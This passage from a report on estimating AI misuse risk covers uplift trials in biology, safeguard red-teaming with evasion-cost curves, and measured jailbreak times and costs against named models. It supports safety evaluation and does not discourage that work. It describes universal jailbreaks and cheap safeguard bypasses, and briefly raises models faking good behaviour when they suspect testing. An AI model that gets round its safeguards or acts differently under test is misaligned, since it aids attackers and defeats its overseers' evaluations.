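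The choice of stand-in changes the estimated effect of the safeguards. Suppose filtering is one of the safeguards in the example, and expected harm would be 240 million dollars a year with an unfiltered, unguarded assistant, 150 million with a filtered but otherwise unguarded one, and 60 million with the assistant as released. The safeguard effect is 180 million if the analyst counts the filter as a safeguard and 90 million if the analyst counts it as part of the model. Residual uplift is 30 million either way. The first half of Bowen and colleagues' definition supports using 240 million as R(pre), but the developer may only have a model it can use to estimate the 150 million.

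A pair of small models could show roughly how much a filter removes. The evidence from O'Brien and colleagues is limited because their tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. Their filtered models could also use the missing information when the researchers supplied it with the question, so how much a filter reduces risk depends partly on what the assistant can look up.

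### How a trial measures the help

With a suitable stand-in for the unsafeguarded assistant, experimenters can measure its effect on people. They recruit volunteers who resemble the attackers of concern and randomly assign them to a control group, which can use the internet, or a treatment group, which can use both the internet and the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in skill and diligence. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

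In an uplift trial, the control arm represents the no-assistant scenario. The treatment arm represents the pre-mitigation scenario if the model has no safeguards and the post-mitigation scenario if it has all of them. Anthropic says its trials compare the model with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. To measure uplift over today's world instead of a world before AI, experimenters would have to give the control arm the rival models that attackers can already use.

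Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. In a misuse estimate, people alone represent the no-assistant scenario, and people with AI represent the unsafeguarded or safeguarded scenario, depending on whether the system has safeguards. The AI-only condition matches none of the three scenarios, but it shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's output.

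A trial that also tests the model alone can show whether people lower its score. If people alone score 20, the model alone 60 and the two together 50, the model has raised people's scores by a factor of 2.5, but they would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to it. An attacker who learned to do that would get more help from the model than the people in the trial did.

Few companies have published trials with people. Of the seven companies covered in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported one. Vaccaro and colleagues also count earlier studies by OpenAI and Meta, but criticise the existing studies for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

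### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received only safety training and, before the researchers assigned them to groups, four hours of training in how to use language models.

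The five tasks used harmless materials to model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The control arm had 76 people with internet access and no language models. The 77 people in the treatment arm could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hong and colleagues state that these models "did not have safety classifiers enabled", but any refusals learned in training would have remained. The treatment arm is therefore close to the pre-mitigation scenario but may not have been entirely free of safeguards.

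Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The clearest difference on an individual task was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher with models than without. Participants with models had the most trouble with DNA assembly, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents.

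Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that the models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35).

The main result leaves open whether the models helped. The observed ratio of success rates was 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with either a large drop in success or a more than twofold rise. The trial was also too small for the success rates it observed. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control arm's actual rate, a model that doubled the odds of success would have produced a significant result only 36% of the time, and about one trial in four would have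 missed even a tripling of the odds.

Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold rise, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. For claims of safety, they recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers set limits in advance and check whether the data rule out effects beyond them. Hong and colleagues' interval would have stayed below an upper limit of three times the control arm's success rate, but with a limit of twice that rate, they could not have ruled out a dangerous effect.

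### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's 2025 trials tested planning on paper. The Opus 4 card describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

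| Trial | Arm | Scenario it represents | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Internet only | No-assistant (pre-AI) | 76 | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Hong and colleagues | Internet and models, classifiers off | Close to pre-mitigation | 77 | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Anthropic | Internet only | No-assistant (pre-AI) | 8–10 | Average score 25% |
| Anthropic | Internet and Sonnet 4, safeguards removed | Pre-mitigation | 8–10 | Average score 42% |
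| Anthropic | Internet and Opus 4, safeguards removed | Pre-mitigation | 8–10 | Average score 63% |

Neither trial had an arm with a fully safeguarded assistant, so neither can show what the safeguards achieve.

Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. It had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but the company considered the result too close to that limit to rule out danger. All participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors in their plans.

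Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, went through two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's risk evaluations, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6. The agentic score was about 2.5 times the control score, almost the same ratio as for Opus 4 a year earlier. But the tasks differed, so the similarity does not show that progress had stopped. And if "agentic" means that the model did the task by itself, the ratio compares AI alone with people alone and does not measure uplift.

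Anthropic ran no trials with people for Opus 5 that July, on the grounds that the model was no more capable than the earlier Mythos 5. It relied on automated tests instead. On one set of virology questions, for example, Opus 5 scored 0.59, while experts averaged 0.221. Such a score measures the model's own ability, but not how much of that ability a novice could use.

Anthropic went back to testing with human participants for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.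 No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These figures rely on people's judgement of the no-assistant scenario instead of a control arm, and such judgements may be unreliable. Over the six weeks of the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

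Anthropic had also changed the focus of its assessments by then. As MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its assessments now concentrate on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. This focus may be sensible for deciding on the next level of protection, but it produces little new evidence about novices, whose attempts Clymer and colleagues set out to estimate. MCNAIR asks for more evaluations with human participants and for independent risk assessments.

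### Why a ratio is not a risk

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the uplift ratio as their main measure, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. The ratio has no unit, so researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. Expected harm, however, depends on differences in the probability of success. In the following invented figures, people make 100 attempts a year and each success does 10 million dollars of damage.

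| Success without the assistant | Success with it | Ratio | Difference, percentage points | Added harm, millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30 | 300 |
| 0% | 0.1% | Infinite | 0.1 | 1 |

The first two assistants have the same ratio, but the second adds 200 times as much harm. The third has an infinite ratio and adds the least harm. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has enabled someone to do a task they could not do before, and they recommend the closest scrutiny. The warning is useful, but an infinite ratio does not show how often the newly capable people would succeed.

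In a small trial, the ratio of the two groups' success rates may also be infinite by chance. If a control group had ten people, each with the 6.6% chance of success seen in Hong and colleagues' control arm, there would be about an even chance that nobody in it succeeded. The ratio would then be infinite if even one person in the other group succeeded.

High control scores limit how large the ratio can be. Anthropic's control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score with Claude would have produced a ratio of 4, below the threshold of 5. Anthropic reported both groups' scores, so readers can see this limit and calculate the difference between the groups, which was 38 percentage points for Opus 4.

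A plan that scores 63% on the rubric may still fail because of one critical error, so the score is not the plan's probability of success. The real success rate could be close to zero in both groups, even though one scored 2.5 times as high as the other.

### From a trial score to expected harm

Experimenters can't ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe but resemble parts of one. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never required participants to combine the steps into a single project. These choices probably made success more likely in both arms. Their effect on uplift is harder to judge, because it depends on how much a model would have helped with the parts left out. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, which also involve hands-on skill, access to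 materials and persistence.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking proxies by testing whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones. In their example, a proxy passes if the prediction explains more than a quarter of the variation in results, which could leave almost three quarters unexplained.

Trial participants also differ from real attackers in motivation and time. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and barred them from studying the tasks outside the 39 sessions, which totaled 156 hours. A determined attacker could work much longer, but would have no free laboratory and would fear arrest. Anthropic's planning trials lasted at most two days, whereas Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only after two weeks. A short trial can understate uplift if a model mainly helps people get past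 the early obstacles, as results on the intermediate steps in the laboratory trial suggest.

Trial results also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues' participants gained access to two newer models before the eight weeks were over, and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. New trials would be reserved for spot checks and worrying forecasts. Anthropic's experience with Opus 5 is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. The model did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests. But when Anthropic had both models plan a 24-hour protein-design project, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other.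 Three runs are weak evidence, but they show how models with similar test scores can differ in usefulness.

Even a perfect trial would not measure changes in the number of attempts or the damage per success. In the invented example, the 30 million dollars of expected harm without the assistant could come from 30 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a billion dollars of damage. If the unsafeguarded assistant raised that chance to 0.4% and also doubled the number of attempts, expected harm would be 240 million dollars. An analyst who used the trial's fourfold rise but kept the number of attempts at 30 would estimate 120 million, half of R(pre).

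## The assistant with safeguards: how much they hinder misuse

In the invented example, safeguards reduce expected harm from $240 million a year to $60 million. To estimate the lower figure, an analyst has to know how much the safeguards hinder someone who keeps trying. Developers sometimes publish the share of harmful requests that the assistant refuses, which is easier to measure.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

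Testers measure an assistant's refusal rate by sending it a list of harmful requests, typically in plain words, and counting how many it declines. Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026).

Someone planning an attack won't give up at the first refusal. Suppose two assistants each refuse 98 out of 100 plain requests, but a determined user needs ten minutes to start getting useful answers to those 98 from the first assistant and two weeks from the second. The first is far more dangerous, despite the identical refusal rates. The refusal rate also gives every request the same weight, so the two answered requests could be textbook facts or the two hardest steps of a project.

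A developer can also raise an assistant's refusal rate for harmful requests by making it refuse more of everything, so that rate means little unless the developer also publishes the false-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests refused. Suppose an assistant receives a million biology questions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filters block 98% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. They block 98 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate. Cutting the false-refusal rate to 0.05% would lower the number of legitimate requests blocked to about 500.

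Plain requests are still worth testing because the test takes little effort and can expose a weak safeguard. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that even within one category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, with no safeguard to get past. A low refusal rate therefore shows that safeguards are weak, though they may also be weak when the rate is high.

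### The safeguard evaluation step by step

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) gives developers a five-step process. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are considering, list the safeguards, gather evidence that the safeguards work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The list can include system safeguards, which stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the assistant; access safeguards, which keep attackers from using it at all; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in.

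The process allows many kinds of evidence, including refusal tests on existing datasets. Clymer and colleagues built on it but chose evidence they could convert into an estimate of risk. Their safeguard evaluation measures how long a person needs to get harmful requests answered.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests. The requests should cover every stage of the path to harm, in roughly the same proportions as a real attacker's. A realistic set could be dangerous, so the developer may substitute safer requests, but it must show that they are a fair replacement, for example by showing that it trains the safeguards to refuse them just as thoroughly. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set. If they did, they could fit the safeguards to those requests, and the test would no longer show how the safeguards perform on others.

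A red team then tries to get the requests answered. These are people the developer pays to try to get past its safeguards, which in this test are like those planned for release. When a tester thinks the assistant has provided the information, they submit the relevant parts of its output to a grader, who scores them from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the pre-mitigation assistant's answer). The tester learns the score, may try again after a short wait, and moves on once the score is high enough.

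Each tester's results form an evasion-cost curve, which relates the time spent on getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. If the tester would have lost an account along the way, the developer adds a time penalty that it has estimated in a separate test. The following invented figures show the hours that three testers needed for a set of 20 requests:

| Requests fulfilled | Tester A | Tester B | Tester C |
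|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 31 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 32 | 40 | 150 |
| 20 | 34 | 80 | Not reached |

Tester A spent 30 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes a safeguarded model answer nearly any request as the unsafeguarded one would. After that, each further answer took almost no time. Tester B needed about four hours for every request. Tester C found the requests increasingly hard and stopped after ten. Tester B was the quickest to get one answer, but tester A was the quickest to get all 20. The time to the first answer is therefore a misleading measure for any project that needs many answers.

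The developer finally combines the curves into a single estimate. Clymer and colleagues write E(r) for the total time a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests, and treat it as a random variable because people differ in skill and luck. In the table, E(10) is 32, 40 and 150 hours for the three testers, an average of 74. An attacker willing to spend 60 hours would fail if everyone needed the average time, but two of the three testers got their ten answers in under 60 hours. The model therefore has to use the whole distribution rather than only its average.

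Estimating E(20) also means guessing how tester C would have continued. At the pace of the last five requests, 18 hours each, C would have finished after 330 hours. If C had found A's method, a few more hours might have been enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such extrapolation is difficult and recommend continuing the tests for as long as the assistant is in use.

Sometimes experts can judge from the curves alone that the assistant is of little use to an attacker, because getting past the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save. In less clear cases, the analyst has to calculate how the time lost to evading the safeguards changes an attempt's chance of success, and estimate the risk from that.

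### The unsafeguarded assistant as the yardstick

Clymer and colleagues took the 0-to-1 scale from a 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues on constitutional classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to screen requests and answers. A score of 1 means the tester got as much help as the unsafeguarded assistant would have given, even if the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences. A safeguarded assistant that makes this mistake can still earn a full score if the unsafeguarded one makes it too. This scoring suits the test, which measures how much help the safeguards take away. The capability tests cover how good the help was to begin with.

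The accuracy of the scores depends on how closely the helpful-only model, which supplies the reference answers, matches the true unsafeguarded assistant. Suppose the unsafeguarded assistant would give an answer worth 10 points on an expert's marking scheme, but the helpful-only model's answer is worth 6. A tester who extracts an answer worth 5 points then scores 0.83 instead of 0.5. This makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which raises the estimate of R(post). The weaker reference model also makes the estimate of R(pre) too low, which lowers the estimate of R(post), and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

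The scale is also relative to one model. Half the help of a very capable assistant may be more useful to an attacker than all the help of a weak one, so the scores of two companies' assistants aren't directly comparable.

Grading on a scale has an advantage over counting refusals when a safeguard weakens an answer instead of blocking it. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, automatically hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If the older model gives a vague but relevant reply, a tester who counts refusals must record the safeguard as a failure. A grader could give the same reply 0.2, which is closer to what happened.

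### What makes the test strict

Clymer and colleagues want the evaluation to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it, so they try to make the red team better at evading safeguards than the novices it represents. The measured times should then be shorter than a real novice would need. The developer hires contractors with a track record in this kind of technical work and recruits members of the public through a bounty programme that pays for successes. Contractors receive a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. The developer drops those who do much worse than the rest, to keep the others motivated. Contractors should not own shares in the company, because a shareholder could gain from a release and might not try as hard.

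The testers also have at least as much access and information as a novice would. They can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and they know as much about the safeguards as an attacker could find out. They may start with whichever requests look easiest, while someone working on a real project needs particular answers at particular times.

The way testers submit answers also affects how strict the test is. In the most realistic version that Clymer and colleagues describe, testers don't know the correct answer and face a heavy penalty for a wrong submission, much as an attacker would lose time by acting on bad information. Their own version removes the penalty and limits testers to one submission every five minutes, as Anthropic did in a bounty programme. In the strictest version, testers get the correct answer beforehand and only have to make the assistant produce it, without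 feeding it the answer. This makes their task unrealistically easy, but it means the test still works when a developer uses the same requests for months and testers learn the answers.

If every choice errs towards overstating the risk, the estimate may be too high to be useful. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

### What can make it too optimistic

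Skilled testers can't make up for a poor list of requests. An attacker may follow a route that the experts didn't think of, or one whose questions look too much like ordinary science for the filters to block. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing test tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get it with the rest. In a field with many different routes to harm, the argument depends heavily on this uncertain inference.

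The size of the red team also matters. According to the safety case, testers are more competent than novice attackers on average. But an assistant may have millions of users, and if one gifted user publishes a method, novices who could never have found it can use it. This can happen even when a sound evaluation preceded the release, which is another reason to keep testing afterward.

A test in which nobody succeeds can also miss weaknesses that outsiders will later find. Suppose testers work for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of finding none is e^(−3,000 × rate). That chance is 5% when the rate is about one discovery per 1,000 hours, so the test can't rule out any lower rate with 95% confidence. At a rate just below that limit, people outside the company who spend 20,000 hours trying would make nearly 20 discoveries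 on average. The calculation assumes that outsiders are as skilled as the testers, which may be too pessimistic, and that their methods don't improve over time, which is probably too optimistic.

A last assumption is that the assistant behaves the same way in testing as in use. Clymer and colleagues defended this in 2025, partly by arguing that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That judgement needs rechecking for each new model, especially now that some models often say they suspect they are being tested.

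### Measured strength

AISI has tested leading companies' safeguards by having its own experts attack them. By the time of its trends report, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. AISI says these jailbreaks extract forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards, the same comparison that Clymer and colleagues use. A pass-or-fail test would therefore show no progress, but the systems differed in how long the experts needed to get past their safeguards.

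In its best-known comparison, AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Both tests covered safeguards against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public method for bypassing the earlier system's safeguards. For the later system, experts had to develop a new method, which took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

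Seven hours may be a short delay in an attempt that lasts at least two weeks, but AISI expects a novice to take "far longer" than its experts, without saying how much longer. If a novice took ten times as long, the later system would take about 70 hours, or nearly nine eight-hour working days, and the earlier one less than two hours. The estimate of risk therefore depends heavily on how much longer novices take than experts, which the comparison did not measure.

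AISI adds that its tests recorded only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them. The tests are therefore less demanding than a graded evaluation and, in that respect, may make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

According to AISI, the improvement followed new forms of safety training, more effort by companies to find and fix universal jailbreaks, and extra real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The title of the paper on those classifiers refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming". Because companies adopted these measures at around the same time, the fortyfold difference can't be credited to the classifiers alone.

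Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies reports that experts needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that publishes only its result for biology could mislead readers about how well it prevents cybercrime. Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Filtering the training data may protect open-weight models better. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that its effects would not necessarily survive further training.

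More capable models don't necessarily resist misuse better. Using results from a public competition, AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. A developer whose new model has a higher R(pre) therefore can't assume that its safeguards will also be harder to evade.

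Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a computer does much of the searching, an attacker is limited more by money than by time.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300, less than 1% of the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

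| Test | What differed | Cost of getting past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, biological misuse | Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes and over 7 hours of expert time |
| Davies | Biological misuse and other harmful content | About 5 hours and 10 minutes |
| FAR.AI, chemical, biological and cyber attacks | Four models tested in 2026 | Under $300 each for two models, while the other two held |

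The two models that withstood the tests may still be vulnerable to a more determined attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the full account of the tests, says they covered "widely accessible jailbreaks", whereas AISI's experts also develop new ones. FAR.AI has turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers should block a designated set of readily accessible methods. Several leading models don't meet it, although all the defences it calls for are already in use at other companies. The standard works well as a minimum, since meeting it makes misuse harder for people who rely on public methods, but a developer that meets it doesn't yet know how long a capable red team would need to get past its safeguards.

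### One model, several sets of safeguards

The invented example has one assistant with one set of safeguards, but a developer may offer the same model with several sets, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same way on 1 September 2026. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the more permissive Mythos 5.1 was meant for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and that only certain US organisations could use it at its release.

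In AISI's terms, Mythos has weaker system safeguards than Fable and stronger access safeguards. An evasion-cost curve measured on Fable is a poor guide to Mythos, where an attacker's main difficulty is getting access. Someone could pass the vetting under false pretences, steal an approved account, or already work for an approved organisation. A red team that is given Mythos access on its first day doesn't measure how hard these routes are, so it will find the safeguards weak, and its results will exaggerate the danger if the vetting is good.

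R(post) has to cover all the configurations together. Suppose 22 million of the example's 30 million dollars of residual uplift comes from the general product and 8 million from the version for vetted customers. A developer that evaluated only the general product would report a residual uplift of 22 million and an R(post) of 52 million instead of 60 million. The vetted version's safeguards could be much easier for each user to evade, but that version could still add less harm in total because far fewer people can use it.

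Outside testers may receive yet another configuration. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. This is evidence for R(pre), because it shows what the model can do when little restrains it. It doesn't show how much of that ability a member of the public could obtain, or how long that would take.

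Evaluators have begun to ask for more than one version of a model. SecureBio, which assesses models' biological capabilities before release, tests versions as close as possible to the planned product, including its safeguards, and also requests versions without safety filters or safety training. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, defines an evaluation result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure, where the system includes the model and its tools, settings and safeguards. By that definition, a statement that a model resists misuse is incomplete unless it also specifies the rest of the system and the test procedure.

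GovAI's June 2026 technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which has not been formally peer reviewed, addresses the same problem. It argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, to compare them between companies, or to decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. Its third recommendation is that companies report on the adequacy of safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, instead of once per model. For Anthropic's September release, that would mean separate judgements on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and possibly further ones for different platforms.

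The other recommendations would make those judgements easier to compare. Companies would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the rate of false refusals. They would also report how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards, which are close to the two quantities on an evasion-cost curve. Requirements would become stricter as a model's uplift grows, even within a capability tier. Otherwise a developer could keep the same safeguards on a much more dangerous model until it reached the next threshold. Vetted researchers would get access to capabilities withheld from the public version, with extra oversight to make up for the looser restrictions.

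GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. Those two may matter most for a configuration like Mythos 5.1. GovAI outlines a way to combine results on all these safeguards into "safeguard levels" that would indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. A regulator could use a single level more easily than a set of curves, but the level would depend on how evaluators weigh strong vetting against weak filters. Those weights would have to differ between attackers, since vetting that stops a lone novice may do little against an employee of an approved laboratory.

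## Calculating the risk in each scenario

A red team records hours, and experimenters record success rates and scores. Clymer and colleagues convert such results into expected harm per year using what they call an uplift model. The model is a few formulas simple enough to work through by hand, and AISI links to an interactive version. The same formula gives the risk in all three scenarios, with only one input changing between them.

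### The formula

In each scenario, the risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where

- a is the expected number of attempts per year
- D is the expected damage per successful attempt
- f(t) is the willingness to pay, the distribution of the time t that actors are prepared to spend on an attempt
- p(t) is the time-cost curve, the probability that an attempt succeeds if the actor spends time t on it

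The integral is the average probability of success across all actors. For each possible length of attempt, the analyst multiplies the chance of success by the share of actors who persist that long, then adds up the results. Multiplying the average by *a* gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by *D* gives the expected harm.

Threat experts estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none(t), the curve for people without the assistant. They also use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate p_pre(t), the curve for people with the unsafeguarded assistant. The analyst then uses p_pre(t) and the red team's results to calculate p_post(t), the curve for people with the safeguarded one.

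Because a, D and f(t) are the same in every scenario, the assistant can affect risk only by changing how likely people are to succeed in a given time. An error in a or D also scales all three risks by the same factor. If the experts guess twice the true number of attempts, R(none), R(pre), R(post) and residual uplift all double. The share of R(pre) that the safeguards remove, which is 75% in the invented example, stays the same.

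The formula for R(none) in the May 2025 text uses the pre-mitigation curve, p_pre, where the definitions require p_none. AISI's web pages about the paper mention no correction. An analyst who followed the printed formula would calculate uplift as R(post) − R(pre). In the example, that gives 60 − 240 = −180 million dollars a year, which wrongly implies that releasing the assistant prevents harm.

### From the unsafeguarded curve to the safeguarded one

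Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards cost an attacker time and change nothing else. Someone with the safeguarded assistant makes the same progress as someone with the unsafeguarded one, but reaches each stage later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the assistant has answered, and Q is the number an actor makes per unit of time when nothing stands in the way. The productive time, r/Q, is how long the work would take with the unsafeguarded assistant. E(r) is the evasion time, which is the extra time the actor spends getting around the safeguards for those r requests. Under the rule, the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant after the productive time plus the evasion time equals the chance with the unsafeguarded assistant after the productive time alone.

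Suppose an actor makes 10 requests a month and, with the unsafeguarded assistant, has a 4% chance of success after one month. If getting the same 10 answers from the safeguarded assistant takes three extra months, the chance reaches 4% only after four months. If evading the safeguards always takes three times as long as the work itself, the actor takes four times as long to reach each stage. The chance of success by time t with safeguards, p_post(t), then equals the chance by time t/4 without them, p_pre(t/4).

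### Deriving 30, 240 and 60 million dollars

Many combinations of attempts, success rates and damage could produce the three risks in the example. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. Half the actors give up after one month and half after five. The chance of success grows by 0.5 percentage points each month without the assistant and by 4 with the unsafeguarded one. Actors using the safeguarded assistant spend three times as long evading the safeguards as doing productive work, so their chance of success grows by 1 point each month.

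| | No-assistant | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 1 month | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Success after 5 months | 2.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Average success | 1.5% | 12% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year, from 20 attempts | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected harm, millions of dollars a year | 30 | 240 | 60 |

Each percentage point of average success is worth 20 million dollars a year, which makes it easy to try out other assumptions.

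The actors spend three months on average, so each average in the table is three times the monthly rate. When the curves are straight lines from zero, the risk depends only on the average time actors spend, not on how that time varies between them. If every actor spent exactly three months, none of the three risks would change. Real curves can't stay straight forever, since a chance that grows by 4 percentage points a month would reach 100% after 25 months. The safeguarded curve may also not start at zero, depending on how the safeguards take up attackers' time.

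### Paying once or paying for every answer

In the example so far, an attacker has to spend time on evasion for every answer. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends nearly all of the evasion time at the start. Suppose an actor needs two months to find one and can then use the assistant as if it had no safeguards. Actors who give up after one month never find one, so their chance of success is 0%. Those who persist for five months have three months left to use the assistant, which gives them a 12% chance. The average chance of success is 6%, and R(post) is 120 million dollars a year instead of 60 million.

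A one-off delay would have to last three and a half months, rather than two, to bring R(post) down to 60 million. A two-month delay hinders attackers more than tripling the effort per answer if they give up before about 2.7 months, and less if they persist longer. Someone prepared to spend ten months would have a 10% chance of success if each answer took three times the effort, and a 32% chance with the two-month delay.

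The average length of an attempt is also no longer enough to calculate R(post). If every actor spent exactly three months, each would have one productive month after the delay, average success would be 4%, and R(post) would be 80 million. In the example, R(post) is 120 million because half the actors persist long enough to make good use of the jailbreak.

Safeguards can impose both kinds of cost. If finding a way in takes d months and evasion afterwards takes k times the productive time, the safeguarded curve is

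p_post(t) = p_pre((t − d)/(1 + k))

for attempts longer than d, and zero for shorter ones. The original example has d = 0 and k = 3, and the universal jailbreak has d = 2 and k = 0. With one month to get in and the threefold cost afterwards, only the five-month actors succeed, at a rate of 4%, and R(post) is 40 million.

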